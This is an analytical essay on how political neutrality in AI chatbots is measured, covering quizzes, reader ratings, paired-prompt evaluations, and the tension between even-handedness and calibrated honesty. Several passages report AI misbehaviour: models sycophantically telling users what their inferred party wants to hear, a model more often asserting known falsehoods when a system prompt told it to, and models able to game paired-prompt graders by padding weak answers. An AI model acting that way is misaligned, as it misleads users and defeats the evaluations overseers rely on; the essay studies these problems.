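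Models don't necessarily drift into false balance when users push them. For *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) collected 135,000 replies from three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, varying how sceptical the user sounded. In single replies on climate, none of the models retreated to false balance. One, Llama, used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. But its rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened under the same pressure, and it became less firm about climate facts over five turns of growing scepticism. Cheon didn't test an instruction to be neutral, which could have a very different effect.

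### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post put 30 political questions to six chatbots, limiting each answer to 30 words. It recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab promotes as a conservative model, did so in 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

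One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini gave an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. Its answer was the best of the six if neutrality means equal space. But most Republicans don't favour wars of conquest, so it's hard to see which side the other five models treated unfairly.

The Post's figures show that most models, when limited to 30 words, often used them all on one side, usually the left. They don't show whether the evidence supported that side, or how the models answer people who set no word limit.

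A critic repeated the test with two of the models and found that the results depend heavily on the set-up. The changes in this table are cumulative.

| Set-up | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published figures | 80% | 43.3% |
| Word limit removed | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Whole system prompt removed | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

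The system prompt had also included instructions to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title. The critic suspected that the word "essay" led the models to argue for one side, although the measured effect was within the margin of error.

The replication gives reason to doubt that the 80% figure describes ordinary use, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. Under stricter scoring, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers in the last row showed at least some preference for the left-leaning arguments, although only 21% failed to present the right-leaning ones properly. A model can therefore mention both sides nearly every time and still usually favour the same one.

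The scoring was uncertain. The critic used two newer AI models as judges, one from each company whose model was being tested. One judge matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, but the judges sometimes disagreed about answers that discussed right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. One judge counted such answers as two-sided. An honest answer about warming that mentions the sceptics' case would look much the same, so its score could depend on the judge.

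Removing the fringe questions doesn't solve this problem. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This filter measures how popular the answers are, not how well the evidence supports them. Most Republicans in the 2015 Pew survey did not see human activity as the main cause of climate change, so a question about the cause would probably stay in the test. A model that gave the correct answer would count as left-only.

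### Political quizzes

Most earlier studies gave models political quizzes, most often the Political Compass Test, a website. People respond to 62 statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the test scores them from −10 to 10 on an economic axis and a social axis.

Honest answers can keep a model from scoring at the midpoint of a political quiz. Suppose a quiz has three factual statements. Strong agreement counts for two points and mild agreement for one, towards whichever side tends to make the claim, and disagreement counts towards the other side. Negative scores are left of centre. An honest model strongly agrees that humans are causing most of the current warming (−2) and that rent control reduces the supply of rentals (+2). The third statement is that moderate minimum-wage rises reduce employment. The evidence is mixed, but there is no middle option,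 so the model must choose mild agreement (+1) or mild disagreement (−1), and its total can't be zero. The same model would score left of centre if the quiz omitted the rent control statement, and right of centre if it omitted the warming statement instead.

The Political Compass consists mostly of opinions, but it includes some factual claims. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) cites the statement "Astrology accurately explains many things." The website doesn't publish its scoring, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers and worked out the weights from the results. They found that every statement except one about monopolies affects the score. A model that correctly rejects astrology therefore shifts its measured political position, if only by a fraction of a point.

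A midpoint score doesn't prove that a model is moderate. Random answers average out to the exact centre, and Debevc and colleagues warn that the smallest of their eight models may have scored near the centre because they barely responded to the content of the statements. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) similarly suggests that base models, which have had no post-training, score near the centre because they often answer incoherently.

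Faulborn and colleagues tested models on better-documented survey questions as well as the Political Compass, but their definition of bias has a similar weakness. They gave each model every statement and its reverse, and they treat a model that agrees with both as unbiased. This is defensible for opinions, because a model might argue either side. But a model contradicts itself if it agrees both that humans cause most global warming and that natural changes cause most of it.

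Quiz results are also unstable. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models changed their answers when they didn't have to choose one of the four options, and also when the question was paraphrased. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two quizzes. Elon Musk's Grok scored noticeably further right on the Political Compass than in earlier tests, but the Pew Research Center's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal".

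The model's impression of who is asking may matter most. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. When the user gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. It changed much less when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, rising to 85–93%. The models seemed to treat unidentified users as liberal. When asked which answer such a user wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

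Any test that averages over users has a loophole. A model could score close to the midpoint overall by telling Democrats what Democrats think and Republicans what Republicans think. On a contested empirical question, it would then give some users an answer it had reason to think was false.

### What readers perceive as slanted

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant by putting 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and having more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Readers saw the largest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, which they rated on average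 as close to neutral.

The agreement between the parties is important because if only Republicans had seen a slant, they might just have disliked the answers. One model from Alibaba said the United States should abolish the death penalty, without mentioning victims' families or possible deterrence. Readers judged this left-leaning, which seems fair whatever one thinks of executions. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, readers saw less slant and rated the answers better.

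Westwood, Grimmer and Hall mostly chose questions that depend on values, so their results don't show how readers would react to an honest answer about warming. Hall told Harrison that the answers users see as neutral may differ from the correct ones. He thought readers might even take a "just the facts" tone as a sign of bias, and planned to test this.

Psychologists have repeatedly found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Someone who rejects human-caused warming will probably think an honest answer about it leans left, while a supporter of rent control may think an honest answer about rental supply leans right. A developer who needs both answers to be rated as having no slant would have to soften both. An honest answer on the minimum wage could probably get that rating, since it gives each side some support.

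Averaging can also hide disagreement. If every Democrat rates an answer as leaning right and an equal number of Republicans rate it as leaning left, the average is zero, even though nobody thinks the answer is neutral.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues avoid that problem by looking at each side's approval separately. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the average approval that the two sides of an issue give an answer y, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let P be the set of answers for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Economists call this set the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is then

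y* = the answer y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

Restricting the choice to the frontier rules out answers that both sides dislike equally. In the study, Grok's usual answers had nearly the same approval from each side, at 0.60 and 0.61, but they were on the frontier for only one issue in 20. Usually, some other answer pleased at least one side more without pleasing the other less.

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues took 200 questions on 20 issues, mostly from Reddit posts, and collected 1,600 answers from five companies' models. These included each model's usual answer, plus one-sided and balanced answers that the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to write. A balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Each of 7,434 American participants rated four answers without knowing which model had written them.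 The resulting dataset is called PARETO.

| GPT-5.4's answers | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Conservative only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, the two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5%. Each side's approval of these answers was less than 10% below its approval of answers that took its own side. This drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. The balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. Few participants disliked them, but those who did complained relatively often that they presented two sides where only one was valid. One wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

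This version is the most carefully defined of the four, and the results on questions of value are encouraging. People who disagree about gun control can largely agree on what a fair answer about it looks like.

### Equal approval on a factual question

Stray and colleagues deliberately left out purely factual questions, so nobody knows how their rule would work on them. The rule's likely effect depends on why people approve of an answer.

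Suppose a model states a probability c that humans are causing most of the current warming. One side's estimate is 0.9 and the other's is 0.3, and each side's approval is 1 minus the distance between c and its estimate. Every c from 0.3 to 0.9 is on the frontier, because any change within that range raises one side's approval and lowers the other's. Approval is equal at the midpoint, 0.6. The calculation doesn't use the evidence, which supports a probability of about 0.99.

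The same calculation for all three running cases is below. The two sides' beliefs are invented, and the evidence column is a rough illustration.

| Claim | Probability the evidence supports | What the two sides believe | Answer with equal approval | Extra Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing most of the current warming | 0.99 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Rent control reduces the supply of rentals | 0.95 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
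| Moderate minimum-wage rises reduce employment | 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |

The rule does little harm on the minimum wage only because the evidence happens to lie near the middle of what people believe.

Stray and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would bring the neutral answer closer to the facts, though they leave this for future research. They also cite Martel and colleagues (2025), who found that political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking.

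Adding a penalty for inaccuracy to the example shows what this hope requires. Let b be a side's own belief, e the probability the evidence supports, and k how much readers care about accuracy compared with agreement. Approval is then

s = 1 − |c − b| − k|c − e|.

If k is less than 1, each side still prefers its own belief. Both sides deduct the same amount for inaccuracy, so approval is still equal at 0.6. If k is greater than 1, both sides prefer c = e. The honest answer is then the only one on the frontier, and it counts as neutral even though one side gives it 0.91 and the other 0.31. In this simple model, the rule favours honesty only if readers care more about accuracy than about agreement.

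They would also have to agree on what the evidence shows, and people who reject human-caused warming usually dispute the evidence for it too. Participants in the survey rated each answer for approval, fairness, bias and several other qualities, and the ratings correlated strongly. Stray and colleagues note that readers' judgments of whether news is accurate, fair and honest also correlate strongly. If people can't easily separate accuracy from general approval, asking them about accuracy won't help much. But PARETO's questions had no correct answers, so its data can't show how large k is.

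Under this rule, someone must also decide which sides count. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position when enough people hold it, rather than when it is plausible. In one version, a system that recognises four positions must represent any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population. About 30% of Americans believed in 2016 that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, so that claim could qualify.

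### Why outcome measures are still useful

The best argument for outcome measures is that an honest answer does little good if people don't trust it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Those who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party changed their minds less. Even without that message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. A government chatbot with that reputation might fail to correct many people's mistakes about benefits or vaccines, even if its answers were accurate.

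Better answers may not be enough to repair such a reputation, since the message in the experiment changed people's opinion of ChatGPT without changing how it was designed to answer. But PARETO suggests that the answers matter, because people who approved of an answer were also more likely to trust the model and want to use it again. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that readers saw as unslanted. If so, developers don't have to choose between pleasing their users and being even-handed, at least on questions of value.

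On those questions, outcome measures also do not reduce accuracy. No evidence can show whether the death penalty is just, so a model can give each side's best case without omitting a correct answer. Readers may also notice loaded words and missing arguments that a developer, or another AI model acting as judge, has overlooked. According to Hall, AI models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

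Hall thinks a model should lay out the main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, and say when the evidence is overwhelming, so he doesn't want equal outcomes everywhere. He gives the example of a user who asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google soon fixed that answer, but Hall thinks developers still have to build models that reliably tell when to survey opinion and when to give a direct answer.

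## Neutrality as the same standard for every side

Neutrality of treatment allows an answer to favour one side only if the evidence does. A model that treats both sides alike would have reached the opposite conclusion, in the same tone and with the same confidence, if the evidence had pointed the other way. Unlike equal approval, this standard never requires a model to move its answer away from the evidence. But it is harder to check, because a tester can't tell from one answer how the model would have responded to different evidence. Encyclopedias and broadcasters worked on this problem long before AI companies did.

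### Due weight and due impartiality

Under Wikipedia's policy of due weight, each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. A view's popularity with the public or with Wikipedia's editors doesn't count. In 2003 Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, offered a rule of thumb. An editor should easily find standard reference works that support a majority view, and should be able to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. The view of a tiny minority doesn't belong in a general article, so the article on the Earth needn't discuss the belief that it is flat.

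The due-weight rule avoids false balance on global warming and rent control. But a view's share of the sources or experts is not the probability that it is true, since several studies may share the same data or flaw. A model that follows the rule still has to state its confidence separately.

Judges also disagree about how well a text meets the standard. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared articles on 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Elon Musk's Grok model. Four AI judges were given a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy, and all four, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia. But DeepSeek rated 86.9% of all the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. An agency could probably use such judges to rank two texts, but a pass mark would mean little unless the agency also specified which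 judge to use.

British broadcasting has a similar standard. The BBC must show "due" impartiality, which its guidelines define as adequate and appropriate to the subject and the audience. The geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage in 2011 and praised most of it, but found that producers sometimes applied the impartiality rules so rigidly that they gave fringe opinions too much attention.

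The BBC took years to correct the undue weight it gave to critics of mainstream climate science. In February 2014, its *Today* programme put Nigel Lawson, a former finance minister who rejected mainstream climate science, against the climate scientist Brian Hoskins. The BBC's complaints unit found that the item had given Lawson's views undue weight. In 2017 Lawson returned and falsely said that average world temperature had fallen slightly over the past decade, and the presenter didn't challenge him. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, ruled that the interview broke its accuracy rules.

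In September 2018 the BBC's director of news, Fran Unsworth, told staff in a briefing on climate coverage that impartiality did not require them to include people who deny climate change outright, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny the result of a football match. Sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do. This standard is close to the epistemic criterion, under which a question is open only where the evidence leaves room for more than one answer.

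### Anthropic's paired prompts

AI companies need a standard that a computer can apply to thousands of answers. Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour, and tests this by comparing pairs of answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the current version, which has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might ask for two persuasive essays on healthcare policy, one for each party. The model answers each request separately, and another AI model grades the two answers together.

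The grader uses three criteria. The main one, even-handedness, is whether the two answers are similarly helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score low. The other two are whether the answers acknowledge opposing perspectives, for example with "however" or "although", and whether the model refuses either request.

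In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The differences among the top four were too small to mean much, and Anthropic could not run every model with the same settings.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader, so Anthropic checked its verdicts against those of other models. Claude agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex, or in which both answers were helpful but one had better evidence. Claude marked both kinds down.

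Newer models score higher on even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came mainly from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

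The September results for Mythos 5.1 also show that a model can become more even-handed but less honest. Anthropic found the model less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. It more often obeyed system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. Nothing suggests that the gain in even-handedness caused this. But a federal agency writes its own system prompts, and an even-handedness score would not reveal this problem.

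In October 2026 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The AI-run site tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on its own 36 mirror-prompt pairs, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed 34 to 36 of them. A test that small can't confirm the 99% figure, because even a perfect 36 out of 36 is consistent with a true rate of about 90%.

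The mix of requests also matters, because a model could handle writing tasks evenly and still lean to one side when someone asks what is true. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, and people used them to follow the news, research policy and learn about candidates, among other things. Many of the paired prompts instead ask for essays, arguments, stories or jokes.

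### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI grades each answer by itself instead of comparing two. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The versions range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. An AI grader then looks for five kinds of bias:

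- **User invalidation:** the answer dismisses the user's political viewpoint in a way that goes "beyond factual disagreement", for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** the answer repeats and amplifies the user's slant.
- **Personal political expression:** the model presents a political opinion as its own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** the answer emphasises one perspective where several legitimate ones exist and the user didn't ask for a single side.
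- **Political refusal:** the model declines a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI's bias scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier models. The worst-case scores for those earlier models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, charged prompts produced more, and charged liberal prompts produced the most.

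OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates how often political responses are biased. If political topics made up 5.75% of ChatGPT's traffic, as they do of Claude's, up to about 0.17% of political responses would be biased. That would still be rare, though the estimate relies on OpenAI's own grader.

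The researchers told Axios (*OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*) that the public probably sees more bias than they measured, and that OpenAI would publish more results in the following months. The published test left out answers that use web search, although the choice of sources can slant an answer.

### Forum AI's rules for each kind of prompt

Forum AI, a company that evaluates other companies' models, assumes that what counts as a neutral answer depends on the question. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed senior experts from fields such as intelligence, journalism, law and economics, and turned the experts' reasoning into a flowchart. The judge uses it to classify each prompt, then applies the standard for that type of prompt.

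| Type of prompt | Example | What neutrality requires |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "Argue for a carbon tax" | Do the task well; refusing is a failure of neutrality |
| Loaded | "Why did the tax cut pay for itself?" | Correct a false premise without overcorrecting |
| Normative | "Should we ban handguns?" | Present the positions without steering the user |
| Open-ended | "Explain the debate over rent control" | Claim nuance only if the content is really complex |

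The examples here are invented. Purely factual questions are another type. The standards also penalise false equivalence, or false balance, which the other two companies' criteria do not. Answers receive a verdict of "approximate neutrality" or not, and those that fail receive a separate judgment about which way they lean.

To find out whether experts could apply the standards consistently, Goldfarb and colleagues had two of them label about 160 pairs of prompts and answers independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α,

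α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts reached 0.72. If half the answers were neutral, chance would produce disagreement about half the time, so an α of 0.72 would mean that the experts agreed on roughly 86% of answers. On the direction of the lean they reached only 0.65, just below the minimum of 0.67 that Forum AI had set.

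The AI judge then had to reproduce the experts' final verdicts. It scored 0.86 on F1, a measure that combines how many of a judge's labels are correct with how many of the right cases it finds. It misjudged about 22 of 159 answers. That is a good result for a vague concept, but the judge makes too many mistakes for an official to penalise a vendor over a single answer.

Forum AI has a stronger claim to independence than a developer that grades its own model, and it keeps its prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. But it hasn't yet reported results for its factual accuracy judge, and these matter because detecting false equivalence requires identifying which claim has better evidence. The 0.86 covers all types of prompt, so the figure may be higher or lower for the questions that matter most here, where the evidence strongly favours one side.

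### When mirrored prompts are not mirror images

Paired-prompt tests compare how a model treats two requests, on the assumption that both deserve similar answers. That assumption is reasonable for two essays on gun control but wrong when one request rests on a false premise.

Suppose a tester sends these two questions:

- What research shows that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing?
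- What research shows that rent control increases the supply of rental housing?

An honest model can answer the first at length, starting with the San Francisco study. For the second, it has to explain that little research finds this, and it might add that some laws exempt new buildings and may not discourage construction. The answers differ in depth, strength of evidence and how far they accept the user's premise. A grader who follows Anthropic's criterion literally would mark the pair down. The model could improve its score by padding the second answer with weak studies, or by leaving the best study out of the first.

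The same pair of prompts about moderate minimum-wage rises and employment would cause no trouble, since a model can cite serious research for either answer. So the paired-prompt test is fair when the evidence is roughly even and becomes less fair as the evidence becomes more lopsided.

A model can write advocacy without endorsing it. If a user asks for a persuasive essay arguing that natural changes cause most global warming, the model can help as much as it would with the opposing essay and still be honest, provided it invents no evidence. The essay may still be less convincing than the opposing one, because fewer true facts support it.

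The size of the problem depends on how many pairs involve a fact that favors one side. If 5% of the 1,350 pairs had a false premise on one side, a model that corrected every one and lost the point each time could score at most 95%, while a model that accepted the false premises could score 100%. Mythos 5.1's 98.3% means it failed only about 23 pairs. Perhaps few pairs involve such facts, perhaps the grader excused differences that the evidence justified, or perhaps the model presented uneven evidence as balanced. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but an outsider could find out, because Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions as *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*.

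Anthropic says it wants Claude to be factually accurate and to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", which implies that Claude should not present settled facts as evenly disputed. But it has also trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. An honest answer about global warming makes that difficult. In the 2015 Pew survey, Democrats were about 2.6 times as likely as Republicans to say that human activity was the main cause. If someone thought a speaker was equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican, and then learned only that the speaker held this view, they should put the probability of a Democrat at about 72%.

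| Evaluation | Honest answer that favours one side | False balance on a settled fact |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lose points if the two answers differ in evidence or depth | May gain points by making the answers more alike |
| OpenAI | Allowed, since factual disagreement is not "invalidation" | None of the five kinds of bias covers it |
| Forum AI | Required for factual questions and false premises | Counts as a failure |

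OpenAI's approach therefore avoids penalising honest models but does little to catch evasive ones. Its ban on asymmetric coverage also depends on which viewpoints count as "legitimate", and a grader who judged legitimacy by popularity would still penalise honest answers. A flaw in these comparisons matters more when developers use the comparisons for consistency training, which rewards a model for treating paired prompts alike, because the model may learn the flaw.

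### Swapping the evidence instead of the side

Mirrored prompts change the side a user takes but keep the facts the same. Psychologists have long used a test that changes the facts instead, by reversing a study's result and seeing whether people judge the study by the same standard.

In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper had 48 students each read two studies, one that found the death penalty deterred murder and one that found it did not. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. The researchers varied which method went with which result. Students on both sides thought the study that supported their view was better designed, whichever method it used.

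Dan Kahan and his colleagues made the test more precise in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which they first circulated in 2013. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of invented results and asked what it showed. For some participants, the table was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

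Only 75% of those who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who did not, so the correct reading is that the cream did more harm than good. The large number in the first cell makes it look effective. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. In both versions, half the tables had their column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer.

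When the table was about guns, people read it correctly more often if the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was about 45 percentage points among people who were good with numbers and 25 points among those who were not. Later researchers, including Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), did not find that skill with numbers makes the bias worse, so that part of the result is doubtful.

A tester can use the same design on a language model by writing a short account of a study, making a copy with the result reversed, and giving the model each version in a separate conversation. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Dash and colleagues assigned eight models various identities and then gave them evidence of this kind about gun control. Models with a political identity were up to 90% more likely to evaluate the evidence correctly when the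 right answer suited that identity. Instructions meant to remove the bias mostly failed. This doesn't show that models without an assigned identity are biased, but a system prompt can assign one. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models also adapt to the user's apparent identity.

Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements, sometimes attributing the statements to people of different nationalities. Without any attribution, the models largely agreed with each other. They agreed less with the same statements when told the author was Chinese, and the effect was strongest in the Chinese model DeepSeek.

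The evidence-swap test has a trap of its own. An unbiased reader has good reason to doubt a study that contradicts a well-supported claim, just as a cook doubts a thermometer that reads 40 °C in boiling water. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that the study is sound once its result is known:

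| Probability of the claim before the study | Study is sound, if it supports the claim | Study is sound, if it contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 82% | 77% |

If the model considers a claim 97% likely, a tester who asks it to rate a supporting study and a contradicting one will see what looks like bias, even if the model reasons perfectly. Comparing how far each study changes the model's estimate has the same problem, because the supporting study raises it to about 99%, while the contradicting one lowers it to about 88%.

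The likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the study's result is if it is right about the claim as if it is wrong, does stay the same. In this example, it is about 4.6 whether the study supports or contradicts the claim. A fair test can convert the model's stated probabilities to odds and divide the odds after the study by the odds before. The answer should be about 4.6 when the study supports the claim and about 1 ÷ 4.6 when it contradicts the claim. Kahan's question about what the table shows is also fair, because the answer depends only on the numbers in the table.

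### Whether neutrality is impossible

Some researchers think no test could certify a model as neutral, because no model can be neutral. Jillian Fisher, who also worked on Forum AI's standards, and her colleagues argue this in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025). They define political neutrality as the absence of bias. People disagree about what an unbiased answer would be, and developers introduce biases through training data, algorithms and interaction with users. Fisher and colleagues conclude that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that developers can approximate it.

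The disagreement about baselines is a difficulty. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree inspired their approach, illustrated it in 1986 with a country that sells food to one side in a war. The country helps that side if it keeps selling and harms it if it stops. Whether either choice is neutral depends on what counts as normal. A model deciding how much room to give each argument about abortion faces a similar problem.

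On contested empirical questions, evidence provides a baseline that values cannot. People may dispute the evidence, but being as confident as the evidence warrants is at least the same standard for everyone. Choosing which facts to include still depends partly on values, so this standard reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it.

Because of their training data and algorithms, no model is perfectly neutral, but this rules out neutrality only as a standard that a model must meet completely. No model is perfectly accurate either, and nobody concludes from a few factual errors that truthfulness is an impossible requirement. GSA's June draft required complete neutrality, but its October clause does not.

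Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, and these differ greatly in what they do to an honest answer on a lopsided question:

- **Refusing** to answer, or **avoiding** the political part of a question, asserts nothing false but withholds what the user asked for.
- **Reasonable pluralism,** which presents several views, works well for values. For facts, it depends on a strict interpretation of "reasonable".
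- **Transparency** about a particular answer, or about the whole system, lets users allow for a slant. It fits the executive order's exception for judgments that users can readily see.
- **Uniform neutrality** applies the same approach to every user and is compatible with honesty.
- **Reflective neutrality** adapts to the user's own outlook. On factual questions, this would mean telling some users what the model has reason to think is false.
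- **Diversity** means offering the public many models with different leanings. It does nothing for someone who has to use the one chatbot an agency bought.

### Which kinds of equal treatment fit with calibration

A model can treat people equally in many ways without changing how confident it is in any claim. Equal treatment can conflict with honesty when a tester requires equality in something that should depend on the evidence, such as the model's confidence.

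| What the tester keeps equal | Compatible with calibration? |
|---|---|
| Willingness to help, effort and courtesy | Yes |
| Help with essays that users ask for | Yes, if the model invents no evidence |
| The likelihood ratio for the same study with its result reversed | Yes |
| Number of caveats, or strength of the evidence cited | Only if both sides' claims are equally well supported |
| Share of each side's false claims that the model catches | Not in general |

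The last row follows from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem on risk scores, which applies whenever the two sides are right at different rates.

Calibration can also conflict with neutrality of treatment when a model has limited evidence. Suppose the model can only sort claims into those with strong, moderate and weak support. Each side makes the same number of claims with moderate support, and 70% of side A's and 50% of side B's are true. If the model ignores who makes a claim, it assigns each of these claims a 60% chance of being true. That is calibrated overall, but 10 points too low for side A and 10 points too high for side B. If it instead assigns 70% to side A's claims and 50% to side B's, it is calibrated within each side. But it then gives different answers on identical evidence because of who makes the claim, which violates neutrality of treatment.

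The two goals are fully compatible only if

P(true | evidence, side) = P(true | evidence),

which means that once the model has considered the evidence, knowing which side makes a claim tells it nothing more about whether the claim is true. This is practically so for human-caused warming, where the temperature record leaves nothing for party labels to add. It is less likely for a rumour that is an hour old.

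When the condition fails, the reason usually has nothing to do with the side itself. For example, side A may quote official statistics more often. The model can then treat the use of official statistics as evidence for a claim and give it the same weight whichever side cites them. The more of these reasons a model takes into account, the less it loses by ignoring the label.

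## Who decides what the evidence shows

Even if a model applies the same standard to every side, someone still has to judge which side the evidence favours. The executive order does not name an authority on this. Developers, testers and contracting officers can choose from five main sources, all of which have failed at times.

### Five sources of authority

Expert consensus is the easiest authority to consult. Few officials can evaluate a climate model, but anyone can find out whether most climate scientists think humans are causing the warming. Consensus deserves the most trust when experts have good data and find out quickly when they are wrong. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics had little data when it advised parents of high-risk infants to withhold peanuts until the age of three. In a 2015 trial of 640 such infants, 17% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic to them at age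 five, compared with 3% of those who ate them. Paediatricians then reversed the advice.

A systematic review collects every study that meets criteria fixed in advance, so the reviewer can't pick only the studies they agree with. But any faults in those studies carry over to the review, and journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared 15 pooled estimates in psychology with large, preregistered replications of the same effects. On average, the pooled estimates were almost three times as large as those from the replications. Reviewers can also summarise the same literature differently, as they have with the minimum wage.

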